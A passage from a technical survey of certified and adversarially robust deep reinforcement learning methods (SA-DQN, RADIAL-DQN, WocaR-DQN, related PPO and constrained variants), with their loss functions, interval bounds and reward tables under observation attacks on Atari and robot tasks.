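| | SA-DQN, relaxation | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.000 |
| BankHeist | Plain DQN | 1,308.4 | 56.4 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN, PGD | 1,245.2 | 1,006.0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN, relaxation | 1,235.4 | 1,232.4 | 0.984 |
| Road Runner | Plain DQN | 45,534 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN, PGD | 34,032 | 20,402 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN, relaxation | 44,638 | 44,732 | 0.475 |

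The attack barely reduced the relaxation version's rewards on any game, and a 50-step attack did not reduce them further. The PGD version did as well only on Pong. Its certification rate was zero, which Li and colleagues attribute to PGD optimising a lower estimate of the loss.

On Freeway without attacks, the relaxation version scored 30.0 in every episode, about 12% less than plain DQN's 34.0. On Road Runner, its natural reward was within the noise of plain DQN's (the standard deviations were about 7,000), but more than half of its steps had no certificate.

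Two older defences did worse overall. With attacks on half of the frames during training, the agent scored −21.0 on Pong and 0.0 on Freeway under PGD, and its natural reward on Road Runner halved. A method that trains a certified classifier to imitate a DQN scored 32.5 on Freeway, more than SA-DQN's 30.0, but under a weaker 4-step attack. It scored only 191 on BankHeist.

### When sampling beat the relaxation

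The same paper applies the idea to PPO, where a policy network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution over continuous actions, such as joint torques. An exact total variation distance is inconvenient here, so Zhang and colleagues bound it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. With a fixed covariance matrix Σ and mean μ(s), their penalty for each state is

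$$\tfrac12 \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)$$

At $\hat s = s$ this quantity and its gradient are both zero, so a gradient search that starts at the true state never moves. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) solves this by adding random noise to each step. Zhang and colleagues ran it for 10 steps per state and compared the resulting agents with agents trained with IBP+backward bounds. The table shows the reward under the most damaging of five attacks.

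| Task (radius) | Plain PPO | SA-PPO, SGLD | SA-PPO, relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 733 | 1,403 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 914 | 2,468 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid (0.075) | 884 | 6,074 | 4,690 |

Under attack, SGLD did best on all three tasks, though the results are noisy. On Walker2d, the SGLD agent's standard deviation across episodes was about 1,200, three times its lead. Without an attack, SGLD was ahead on Walker2d and Humanoid but behind on Hopper.

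The experiments don't show why the ranking reversed, but the larger radius is one plausible reason. The robots' inputs are scaled by their typical spread, and radii of 0.05 to 0.075 are more than ten times the 1/255 that Zhang and colleagues allowed for pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The bounds were probably looser as a result, so the penalty may have included policy changes that no allowed perturbation could cause. The robots' policy networks also have only 128 hidden units and at most 376 inputs, which makes a search less likely to miss the worst case than with an image of 7,056 pixels.

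Results for DDPG, an actor-critic method with a deterministic policy, were mixed. Under the strongest attack, SGLD gave higher reward than the relaxation on Ant, Hopper and, narrowly, Reacher. The relaxation gave higher reward on Walker2d (1,986 to 1,210) and on an inverted pendulum (the full 1,000 to 423). Each figure is from the median of 11 trained agents, so the results are less likely to be due to luck in a single training run.

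### Later evaluations

Li and colleagues retested SA-DQN in 2024 at the original radius and found similar rewards. But their certification rate for the relaxation version on Road Runner was 0.819, compared with 0.475 in the original paper and 0.602 in the evaluation by Oikarinen and colleagues. Li and colleagues say they retrained every method from the same plain DQN, but their follow-up, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), reports the same numbers and describes the agents as the officially released ones. So it is unclear whether retraining or a different way of computing the bounds raised the rate.

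The follow-up also attacked the agents at radii larger than the 1/255 they had trained for. These are the rewards under 10-step PGD:

| Game | SA-DQN, PGD, at 3/255 | at 5/255 | SA-DQN, relaxation, at 3/255 | at 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −19.4 | −21.0 | 21.0 | −19.6 |
| Freeway | 20.6 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| BankHeist | 35.6 | 0.6 | 1,208.8 | 1,029.8 |
| Road Runner | 0 | 0 | 20,910 | 3,074 |

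The PGD version scores perfectly on Pong at 1/255 but loses nearly every point at 3/255, so it has little robustness beyond 1/255. The relaxation version holds up much better, especially on BankHeist and Freeway, but it collapses on Pong at 5/255 and loses half its reward on Road Runner at 3/255. Three newer methods (RADIAL-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN) still win nearly every point on Pong at 5/255. Under a second attack on BankHeist at 5/255, however, SA-DQN outscores RADIAL-DQN by 1,051 to 733.

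Other work finds weaknesses in agents trained this way. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) describes methods that only keep the policy consistent as not robust enough against stronger attacks, citing a 2021 paper on adversaries that learn their attack by reinforcement learning. According to Li and colleagues, Korkmaz (2023) found that both SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN agents are susceptible to some perturbation directions that don't depend on the policy.

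The SA-DQN penalty has remained useful longer than the agents trained with it. Andam and colleagues derive new bounds on the lost reward from the objectives of RADIAL and WocaR, and both bounds include an SA-DQN-type penalty as a second term. They think this explains why adding the penalty to either method improves robustness in practice. The bounds are still very loose. In the three-state ring, the strongest adversary reduces the optimal policy's reward by exactly 100, but the RADIAL-based bound is 19,900. Its first term equals the true loss of 100, and the penalty term adds the other 19,800.

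Andam and colleagues also change how training sets the penalty's weight. A fixed κ keeps the weight constant throughout training, and the experimenter has to find a good value by trial. They instead set a target for the worst-case reward, raise the weight while the policy misses the target and lower it once the policy meets it. Their experiments use continuous-control tasks, so it is still unknown whether this would help a Q-network on BankHeist or Freeway.

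## Training with interval bounds: RADIAL-DQN

In SA-DQN, one network has to predict future reward accurately and also keep its scores far enough apart to certify its choice of action. These aims conflict when the true Q-values are close together. A year earlier, *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) had assigned them to separate networks. In its agent, RS-DQN (robust student DQN), a Q-network learns from rewards in the ordinary way, and a student network learns to copy the Q-network's greedy action. The student plays the game during and after training, and only its loss contains a robustness term.

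### A student with certificates

Copying an action is a classification task with the Q-network's greedy action as the correct label, so methods for training certified image classifiers apply to the student almost unchanged. Fischer and colleagues used DiffAI, a framework for training networks by abstract interpretation, with its interval domain, which computes the same bounds as IBP.

Both networks have a dueling architecture, which combines one value for the state with one advantage for each action to produce Q-values. The state's value is the same for every action and does not affect which action has the highest Q-value, so the robustness term covers only the advantages. Training lasted 4 million frames. After the first 500,000, the radius rose gradually from 0 to 1/255 while weight shifted from the ordinary classification loss to the interval loss.

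For each state, Fischer and colleagues then searched for the largest radius at which interval bounds certified the student's action. The table gives averages over 15 games, with the radius in brightness steps out of 255.

| Game | DQN score | RS-DQN score | DQN certified radius | RS-DQN certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 32.5 | 0.000 | 2.03 |
| BankHeist | 222 | 154 | 0.001 | 1.37 |
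| Pong | 20.2 | 5.1 | 0.000 | 1.08 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | 90.5 | 0.000 | 1.38 |
| Road Runner | 9,407 | 5,167 | 0.000 | 1.23 |

The average radius is above one step in all five games, but individual states can have smaller radii. The average therefore does not prove that every action was safe at one step, least of all in Pong.

Fischer and colleagues describe RS-DQN's scores as similar to DQN's but slightly lower. That is true on Freeway and Boxing, but RS-DQN scored three quarters lower than DQN on Pong and almost half lower on Road Runner. The comparison somewhat favours DQN, because it uses DQN's best snapshot from training but the final weights of RS-DQN's student network. Both agents were weak by later standards. The plain DQN that Zhang and colleagues trained on BankHeist scored about 1,300, six times as much as Fischer and colleagues' DQN.

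The scores under attack that later papers quote for RS-DQN come from a second version, whose student was trained on PGD-perturbed frames and has no certificates.

The label identifies the best action but not how much better it is than the others, so the loss weights an almost harmless error as heavily as one that loses the game.

### Two losses from the same intervals

RADIAL (robust adversarial loss), the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, goes back to a single Q-network and makes the penalty depend on the difference between Q-values. The training loss is a mixture:

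$$\mathcal{L} = \kappa\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{nom}} + (1-\kappa)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{nom}}$ is the ordinary temporal-difference loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ depends on certified bounds. κ weights the ordinary loss, whereas in SA-DQN it weights the penalty. Oikarinen and colleagues set κ to 0.8, which worked best on Pong among six values between 0.5 and 0.98. They computed the bounds with IBP to save training time, though any differentiable relaxation would work.

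They tried two forms of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. The strict-bound loss starts from the squared error between the target $y$ and the score of the action $a$ that the agent took. If a perturbation can move this score anywhere between $Q_l$ and $Q_u$, the error is largest at whichever end lies further from $y$. A second part does the same for every other action $b$, measuring how far its score can move from its unperturbed value:

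$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bound}} = \max\left\{(y-Q_l(s,a))^2,\,(y-Q_u(s,a))^2\right\} + \sum_{b \ne a} \max\left\{(Q(s,b)-Q_l(s,b))^2,\,(Q(s,b)-Q_u(s,b))^2\right\}$$

When the radius is zero, this is the ordinary loss. At larger radii it is meant to be an upper bound on the loss under any perturbation within that radius. It isn't quite an upper bound for a dueling network, because Oikarinen and colleagues bound only the advantages and hold the state's value at its unperturbed level, even though a perturbation would change that value too.

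The overlap loss compares actions with each other. Let $D(b) = \max\{0,\, Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)\}$ be the amount by which the chosen action leads $b$ at the unperturbed state. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \sum_{b \ne a} D(b)\, \max\left\{0,\; Q_u(s,b) - Q_l(s,a) + \tfrac12 D(b)\right\}$$

The second factor is the overlap between the two intervals plus a margin of half the lead. It is zero when the most $a$'s score can fall and the most $b$'s score can rise add up to at most half the lead. The first factor gives more weight to overlaps that could cause worse mistakes. Training treats $D(b)$ as a constant, so the network cannot lower the loss just by moving the scores at the true state closer together. Holding the state's value fixed does no harm here, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

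The overlap loss is always zero at radius zero, unlike SA-DQN's penalty with its fixed margin, because each interval is then a single point and the required margin is only half the lead.

Both losses measure how far an attack on the current state can move the scores. Neither perturbs the next state in the target $y$, so the value of that state is computed as if no attacks follow.

### The overlap loss on a safe action

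In the two-action network at the observation (1, 0), with a radius of 0.6, the Q-values are 2.5 and 1, and IBP gives the intervals [1.5, 3.7] and [0, 2.2]. The lead of $a_1$ is 1.5, so the margin is 0.75 and the overlap loss is

$$1.5 \times (2.2 - 1.5 + 0.75) = 2.175$$

No allowed perturbation changes the action, because $a_1$ stays at least 0.3 ahead. The loss would still be 0.675 with exact bounds, because a lead of 0.3 is less than the required 0.75. The interval bounds add another 1.5 to the loss because they put the worst-case lead at −0.7.

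If the two scores had differed by only 0.1 at the true state, with the same overlap of 0.7, the loss would have been 0.075. Overlap between nearly equal actions adds little to the loss, which is appropriate if confusing them does little harm. But the loss uses the network's own estimate of the difference, so it is also small when the network wrongly rates a bad action as nearly as good as the best one.

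Suppose a training step changes the weight that $a_2$'s hidden unit gives to $x_2$ from −1 to −0.5. Both scores at (1, 0) stay the same, but the upper limit of $Q(a_2)$ falls from 2.2 to 1.9 and the loss falls to 1.725. The exact worst-case lead rises from 0.3 to 0.6, so lowering the loose bound has also made the network more robust. But when the true state is (1, −0.6), the score of $a_2$ drops from 1.6 to 1.3. If 1.6 was accurate, the temporal-difference loss pushes the weight back toward −1, and κ determines where the weight settles.

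With the same intervals and a target of 2.5 for $a_1$, the ordinary loss is zero. The strict-bound loss is $1.2^2 + 1.2^2 = 2.88$, because each action's score can move by up to 1.2. This loss would be just as large if $a_1$ led by 10 points and no perturbation could come close to changing the action.

### Training and Atari results

Oikarinen and colleagues started from the plain DQN that Zhang and colleagues had trained for 6 million steps and released, and trained it for another 4.5 million steps with the mixed loss. They raised the radius from 0 to 1/255 over the first 4 million of these steps, then kept it there. SA-DQN was trained for 6 million steps in total, so RADIAL's longer training may explain some of the differences between the two methods.

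The table gives average rewards over 20 episodes. The attack is 10-step PGD on every frame. The greedy worst-case reward (GWC) is the reward from always taking the lowest-scoring action that the bounds cannot rule out. It is available only at 1/255.

| Game | Loss | Natural | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 5/255 | GWC, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Overlap | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,348 | 1,182.5 | 1,344.5 |
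| | Strict bound | 1,318.5 | 1,268.5 | 1,258 | 1,063.5 | 1,232.5 |
| Freeway | Overlap | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 33.25 |
| | Strict bound | 21.75 | 21.75 | 21.75 | 21.75 | 21.75 |
| Pong | Overlap | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| | Strict bound | 9.9 | 13.7 | 13.25 | 1.1 | 2.45 |
| Road Runner | Overlap | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 45,770 |
| | Strict bound | 40,815 | 4,240 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

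Another table in the same paper gives 1,348 as the overlap agent's BankHeist score at 5/255, but here that is its score at 3/255. One of the two is probably a copying error.

With the overlap loss, the RADIAL agent gained robustness at 1/255 while its natural score stayed within 3% of the plain DQN's on all four games. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers chose these games because Q-learning does well on them, so robust training could reduce natural reward more on other games.

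RADIAL's lead over SA-DQN at 1/255 was smaller than the paper suggests. RADIAL scored higher on BankHeist (1,349.5 to 1,237 under attack) and Freeway (33.35 to 30.0), and tied on Pong. On Road Runner, the difference under PGD was far smaller than the standard errors. RADIAL's advantage there was in the guarantees from the bounds, with a certification rate of 0.994 and a GWC that matched its natural reward, while SA-DQN's GWC was 0.

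Some rewards under attack are higher than the natural ones, as on Freeway. The differences are small enough to be noise. Oikarinen and colleagues also attribute them to the attack, which is designed to change the agent's action whether or not the new action is worse.

The strict-bound loss did worse on every game. On Freeway, the agent earned exactly 21.75 at every radius and had a certificate for every step. It may have learned to act much the same whatever the screen showed, which is one way to make every interval narrow. On Road Runner, the agent played well but had no robustness, and its certification rate was zero.

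### How large the margin should be

Oikarinen and colleagues chose a margin of half the lead as a first guess and kept it because it worked. They later tested other shares $c$ of the lead on two games. The original loss is zero whenever the agent took the action with the lowest score, so they also tried a symmetric version that adds a matching term for actions that score higher than the one taken.

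| Margin | BankHeist, natural | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 5/255 | Road Runner, natural | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 0.25$ | 1,347.5 | 1,214.5 | 1,113.5 | 20,385 | 15,135 | 11,220 |
| $c = 0.5$ | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,182.5 | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 |
| $c = 0.75$ | 896 | 896 | 896 | 4,870 | 4,870 | 4,870 |
| $c = 0.5$, symmetric | 1,325 | 1,325 | 1,305 | 34,905 | 35,315 | 21,385 |

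At $c = 0.75$, the combined movement of the two scores may be at most a quarter of the lead. Oikarinen and colleagues think this was too strict and that the agent collapsed to a simple policy, which is consistent with the identical rewards at every radius. With no margin, the agents were not robust enough.

On Road Runner, natural reward fell by more than half at $c = 0.25$. This is harder to explain, because a smaller margin restricts the network less and should leave natural reward the same or higher. The table has no error bars and seems to cover one trained agent per setting, so an unlucky training run could account for some of the drop. Even so, the good Road Runner result depends on $c = 0.5$, which nobody tuned, and the values on either side of it failed.

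The symmetric loss was more robust on BankHeist at 5/255 but lost a fifth of the natural reward on Road Runner. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that enforcing the margin more strictly makes a wrong ranking harder to correct.

### Interval training against radio jamming

*DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar penalty to a simulated radio link with three jammers. Three Double DQNs choose the channel, the transmission power and the modulation (how the signal encodes data). Their inputs include the sensed jamming power, which can be wrong by up to 10 watts per jammer. Each network has three layers of only 32 units.

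For every action whose interval upper bound is above the best action's lower bound, the penalty adds the difference between those bounds. In the two-action network, the penalty is 0.7. This overlap loss has no margin and is not weighted by the best action's lead, so an overlap between two nearly equal actions counts in full.

The output layer also pulls each score $Q$ towards the centre $c$ of its interval, using the function $c + (Q-c)\,e^{-\psi|Q-c|}$ with ψ = 0.005. This function increases only within 1/ψ = 200 of the centre, so if an interval extends further than that, its transformed ends no longer bound the transformed scores inside it.

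With accurate sensing, the agent's throughput was 2.38% lower than an ordinary agent's. Zhao and colleagues then added random errors in 200 runs per error level. With errors of up to 10 watts, the agent's decisions stayed stable, and about 83% of them matched those of the ordinary agent with perfect sensing. Since the agent lost so little throughput, many of the other 17% were probably choices between options of similar value.

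Random errors are much milder than adversarial ones, so these runs are weak evidence for a worst-case guarantee. The paper's proof that the bounds hold is also faulty, because it computes a unit's lower limit from the lower limits of its inputs without checking the signs of the weights. For the unit $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ in the two-action network, this formula gives 1.0 for both limits, while the true range is −0.2 to 2.2. A correct IBP implementation swaps the limits for negative weights, and the simulations may have used one, but the printed formula does not guarantee valid bounds.

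### The loss as an advantage under attack

The overlap loss needs a separate score for each action, which a robot with continuous joint torques does not have. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use a strict-bound loss for PPO. PPO raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage, those that did better than the policy's average in that state, and lowers the probability of the others. RADIAL-PPO replaces each probability with its worst case, the certified lower bound for actions with a positive advantage and the certified upper bound for the others.

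Andam and colleagues rewrite this loss in a simpler form. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy that collected the data, $A$ the advantage under that policy, and $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ the new policy under the worst perturbation. Without PPO's limit on the size of each update, the loss in a state is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_k}\left[\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_k(a \mid s)}\, A(s,a)\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^{\text{wc}}}\left[A(s,a)\right]$$

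The ratio corrects for drawing the actions from the old policy, so both sides are the same average. Suppose the old policy chose each of two actions half the time, with advantages of +1 and −1. The new policy takes the good action 80% of the time, but a perturbation can reduce this to 40%. The average advantage is then 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the loss is 0.2, compared with −0.6 without an attack. Minimising the loss raises the average advantage of the actions the attacked agent would take.

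With three or more actions, RADIAL's worst-case probabilities need not add up to 1, because it bounds each one separately. Its loss is then a weighted sum of advantages rather than an average. Andam and colleagues' version holds for any worst-case policy whose probabilities add up to 1.

The overlap loss for Q-networks has a related form, but their analysis does not cover it. When the chosen action is greedy, $D(b)$ is the value the agent loses by taking $b$ instead. The overlap replaces the probability that an attack makes the agent take $b$, but it can exceed 1 and can be positive for actions that no perturbation triggers.

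The advantage $A$ assumes that no attack follows the current step, so Andam and colleagues' bound on the lost reward also needs the SA-DQN-type penalty. They tested the combination on three simulated robots, against 2,328 learned attackers for each method and robot. The table shows the average reward under the most damaging of three types of attack.

| Robot | RADIAL-PPO | RADIAL-PPO with the policy-change penalty |
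|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,028 | 4,614 |
| Hopper | 859 | 1,054 |
| Walker2d | 543 | 3,977 |

The gain on Hopper is well within the spread between episodes, which was about 900 for the combined method. The gain on Walker2d is much larger. RADIAL alone scored 3,114 on Walker2d without an attack and lost more than 80% of that score at a radius of 0.05.

In the original paper, RADIAL-PPO kept 4,475 of its 5,252 points on Walker2d at a larger radius of 0.075, under an attack that only tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible. Oikarinen and colleagues trained that agent for about twice as many steps as the one in the 2026 tests. But the attackers in the 2026 tests also learned to minimise the agent's total reward, and RADIAL's Atari results include no attacker of that kind.

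## Putting the worst case into the value target: WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN

SA-DQN's penalty and RADIAL's overlap loss both consider one state at a time and assume that no further attack follows. An attacker that learns to lower the total reward can exploit this. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with two policies that both bring the agent home safely when nobody attacks. One takes a route beside a bomb and the other stays well away from it. A penalty could make the two policies equally hard to mislead, but a small mistake on the first route leads to the bomb.

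The three-state ring, where the best policy is worth 100 from every state, shows how mistakes combine. If an attacker can force the wrong action in only S2 or only S3, the value from that state falls to 99. If it can do so in both, it drives the agent round the ring, the agent earns a reward only on every third step, and the value from S1 falls by about two thirds, to 33.67. A penalty that adds up states one at a time includes only the two small losses.

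### A value that expects more attacks

WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust RL), the method of Liang and colleagues, learns a second score for each action, the worst-attack value. It estimates the reward the agent collects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and an attacker then perturbs every later observation. Let $A_{\text{adv}}(s',\pi)$ be the set of actions that some allowed perturbation of $s'$ makes the policy π take. The worst-attack value satisfies

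$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s',\pi)} \underline{Q}(s',a') \right]$$

This update replaces the highest Q-value in the next state $s'$, which ordinary Q-learning uses, with the lowest Q-value among the actions the attacker can force there. If no perturbation changes the action in $s'$, the only action the attacker can force is the policy's own choice.

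Repeated updates converge to the same scores from any starting point. If two sets of scores differ by at most $d$ anywhere, their minima over the same actions also differ by at most $d$, so after one update the difference is at most $\gamma d$. Liang and colleagues show that the scores converge to the policy's value under the strongest attacker.

The update needs only stored transitions. Earlier methods for this problem trained an attacker by reinforcement learning alongside the agent, which, according to Liang and colleagues, doubles the computation and samples required. Computing the greedy worst-case reward requires running each episode to the end in a simulator.

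### A looser bound can only lower the value

Finding the exact set of forceable actions is as hard as exact verification. WocaR-DQN, the version for Q-networks, therefore uses IBP to bound each action's score and applies Oikarinen and colleagues' test for possible actions. The resulting set $\hat A$ contains every forceable action and possibly some others.

Extra actions can't raise the learned value. To see why, let $T$ be the update with the exact set, $\hat T$ the update with $\hat A$, and $q$ the exact worst-attack value, so that $Tq = q$.

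1. A minimum over a larger set is never higher, so $\hat T q \le Tq = q$.
2. Lowering the scores that go into $\hat T$ can't raise the scores that come out. Applying $\hat T$ to both sides gives $\hat T^2 q \le \hat T q \le q$, and so on.
3. The sequence converges to the fixed point of $\hat T$, which therefore lies at or below $q$.

The drop can be large even when the bounds are only slightly too loose. Suppose the attacker can actually change the action only in S2, so the worst-attack value from S1 is 99.01. If the verifier also fails to certify the action in S3, the learned value falls to 33.67. A linear bound on the difference between two scores can remove such spurious actions. Liang and colleagues suggest a tighter relaxation as one way to improve their method.

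The argument assumes exact updates. In practice, a neural network learns the worst-attack value from samples and can overestimate or underestimate it, so the result is an estimate, not a certified return. On two simulated robots, Liang and colleagues found that the estimate followed the trend of the reward under the strongest attack, though on a different scale because training normalises the rewards.

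### How WocaR-DQN trains

WocaR-DQN trains three networks. An ordinary Q-network $Q_v$ learns from rewards as usual, a critic learns the worst-attack value, and a robust Q-network $Q_r$ plays the game. The bounds apply to $Q_r$, since its choices are the ones an attacker would change. Its training target mixes the other two networks:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \left[ (1-\kappa)\, Q_v(s',a') + \kappa\, \underline{Q}(s',a') \right]$$

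The weight κ stays at 0 for the first 2 million steps and rises to 0.5 over the next 4 million. In the published pseudocode, κ multiplies $Q_v$, so training would begin with the worst case alone. The pseudocode probably has the two weights swapped, since the paper's text describes a higher κ as more attention to the worst case.

The loss for $Q_r$ also includes SA-DQN's penalty, weighted in each state by the difference between the highest and lowest ordinary Q-values. The penalty therefore counts for more in states where the choice of action matters. In Pong, the state with the highest weight showed the ball close to the agent's paddle. But ordinary Q-values assume no later attack. In the ring, the weight is 1 in every state, so it would not single out the pair S2 and S3.

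### Atari results against a learned attacker

Liang and colleagues attacked their agents at 3/255 with PGD, with MinBest (which lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action), and with PA-AD, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to reduce the agent's total reward. The rewards are averages over 50 episodes.

| Game | Agent | Natural | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
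| Pong | Plain DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −9.7 | −19.0 |
| | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.7 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 13.2 |
| | WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 19.7 |
| BankHeist | Plain DQN | 1,308 | 0 | 119 | 102 |
| | SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |
| | WocaR-DQN | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,045 | 754 |

On BankHeist, PGD barely lowers RADIAL-DQN's reward, but PA-AD cuts it by more than half. WocaR-DQN scores about 250 points more than RADIAL-DQN under PA-AD, which is over twice the spread between episodes. On Pong, WocaR-DQN's lead over SA-DQN is well within the spread between episodes.

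The RADIAL agent here is weaker than the original, for which Oikarinen and colleagues reported a natural reward of 1,349.5 on BankHeist and 1,348 under PGD at 3/255. Part of WocaR-DQN's lead may therefore come from a poor reproduction of RADIAL. The PGD entries for SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN on BankHeist also have identical means and standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

Training took about 35 hours for SA-DQN, 17 for RADIAL-DQN and 18 for WocaR-DQN, so WocaR-DQN's critic and extra network added little time to a method based on interval bounds.

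The same idea gave larger gains on walking robots, where the base algorithm was PPO. Under the PA-AD attack, Hopper's reward was 856 with SA-PPO, 1,439 with RADIAL-PPO and 2,579 with WocaR-PPO. A method that trained the agent against a learned attacker reached 2,521 but needed about twice as many training steps. The paper describes how the PPO version bounds the actions in three different ways: IBP, IBP+backward and PGD. With PGD, the range could miss actions that an attacker can force, and the estimated value could then be too high.

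### The same construction for safety costs

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this construction to constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. For example, a robot might earn reward for speed and incur cost for crossing a boundary. The critic estimates the highest cost an attacker can force, so it takes a maximum over forceable actions instead of a minimum. Loose bounds add actions that the attacker can't actually force, but these can only raise the estimated cost, which makes the agent more cautious.

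The paper does not apply this change throughout. The printed training loss and the proof still take a minimum, and the appendix still describes the result as a lower bound. A critic trained on the printed loss would learn the lowest cost among the actions an attacker can force, but enforcing a safety limit requires the highest.

In the TCRL experiments, the attacker can change its perturbation only gradually from one step to the next. On a task where a ball must run between safety boundaries, the cost under this attack was 241.5 for an agent without robust training, 29.3 for an agent trained against a cost-maximising attacker, and 1.6 for TCRL. Without its cost critic, TCRL had a cost of 27.6.

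This attack appears to be weak. It aims to reduce reward, but TCRL earned more reward under it than with no attack on all four tasks. An attacker that only tried to maximise cost, without the gradual-change limit, caused a higher cost for TCRL on every task (6.6 on the ball task). With the same radius, an unrestricted attacker can use any perturbation sequence available to the gradual one, so its true worst case must be at least as severe.

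### When the ordinary optimum is already robust

WocaR-DQN treats natural reward and worst-case reward as two goals and mixes them. Li and colleagues argue that the two goals usually coincide. They assume that every observation the attacker can show has the same optimal actions as the true state under the exact $Q^*$, and call this the consistency assumption of policy.

If it holds, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under attack. Whatever the attacker shows, the greedy action for $Q^*$ is still optimal in the true state, so the agent collects the optimal value, which no policy can exceed with or without an attacker. The ring has no best policy under attack because its attacker can show S2 in place of S1, and the two states have different optimal actions.

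Their longer paper, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, places the condition on the attacker instead of the environment. It defines an "intrinsic" attacker that may use only perturbations that preserve the optimal actions, and describes the difference from the usual setting as negligible in complex environments. A real attacker has no reason to obey that restriction, so the condition needs the same justification in either form.

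### Where consistency fails

Li and colleagues prove that every exceptional state lies within ε of a state where two actions tie for best or where $Q^*$ jumps. They estimate the total size of the exceptional set at around $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, so the set is tiny for images.

That estimate holds when the ties are isolated points, but ties usually form a boundary. If the best action is left in one region and right in another, and $Q^*$ changes smoothly, every path between the regions crosses a tie. In a unit square with the boundary down the middle and a radius of 0.05, the exceptional states fill a strip covering 10% of the area, while $\epsilon^2$ is 0.25%. The fraction can be even larger in high dimensions. If the best action depended on whether the average of 7,056 pixels, each between 0 and 1, was above one half, about three quarters of images with independent,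 uniformly random pixels would lie within one brightness step (1/255) of the boundary.

Game frames are very different from random images, so this does not show that the assumption fails in Atari. The assumption is probably reasonable there at a radius of 1/255, because moving a ball or paddle changes some pixels by much more than one brightness step. One real frame is therefore unlikely to be within that radius of another that has a different best action.

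Sensor readings are a harder case. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a car with a GPS error hits a wall because two nearby positions require different steering. Everett and colleagues' collision-avoidance robot has the same problem whenever a small error in the other agent's position determines which side the robot should pass on.

How much return a violation loses depends on whether the action values change gradually or jump at the boundary. Suppose no action's true value changes by more than $L$ per unit of change in the observation. A perturbation of size ε can then make the agent pick an action at most $2L\epsilon$ worse than the best, and the loss over a discounted episode is at most $2L\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1/255, this is $0.78L$. There is no such limit where the value jumps, as it does at a wall.

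### The largest error and the average error

A plain DQN aims for the optimal policy but loses every point under attack, even if that policy is robust. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training measures error. A network never matches $Q^*$ exactly, and its average error can be low even when it is wrong in small regions near every state.

Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1 and one action is truly better by 1 point in every state. A network ranks the actions wrongly only in ten intervals, each 0.0001 wide, centered at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. It chooses the wrong action in 0.1% of states, and its average error can be about 0.001. Yet every state is within 0.05 of one of these intervals, so an attacker who can shift the observed state by up to 0.05 can always force the wrong action.

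A limit on the largest error rules this out. If every score is within δ of its true value at every state, the network can prefer a worse action only where that action's true disadvantage is at most 2δ. In the example, no slices remain if the largest error is below 0.5. Li and colleagues construct a decision process in which some network with an arbitrarily small average error can be attacked near every state, while a small largest error confines the vulnerable states to those near the true boundary. Their result shows that training on the average error permits fragile networks, but not how often it produces them.

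Training can't measure the distance to the unknown $Q^*$, so it uses the Bellman error, the difference between a score and its target. Let $\mathcal{T}Q$ denote the targets computed from the scores $Q$, and let $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ be the largest absolute value over all states and actions. Then

$$\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty \le \|Q-\mathcal{T}Q\|_\infty + \|\mathcal{T}Q-\mathcal{T}Q^*\|_\infty \le \|Q-\mathcal{T}Q\|_\infty + \gamma\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty$$

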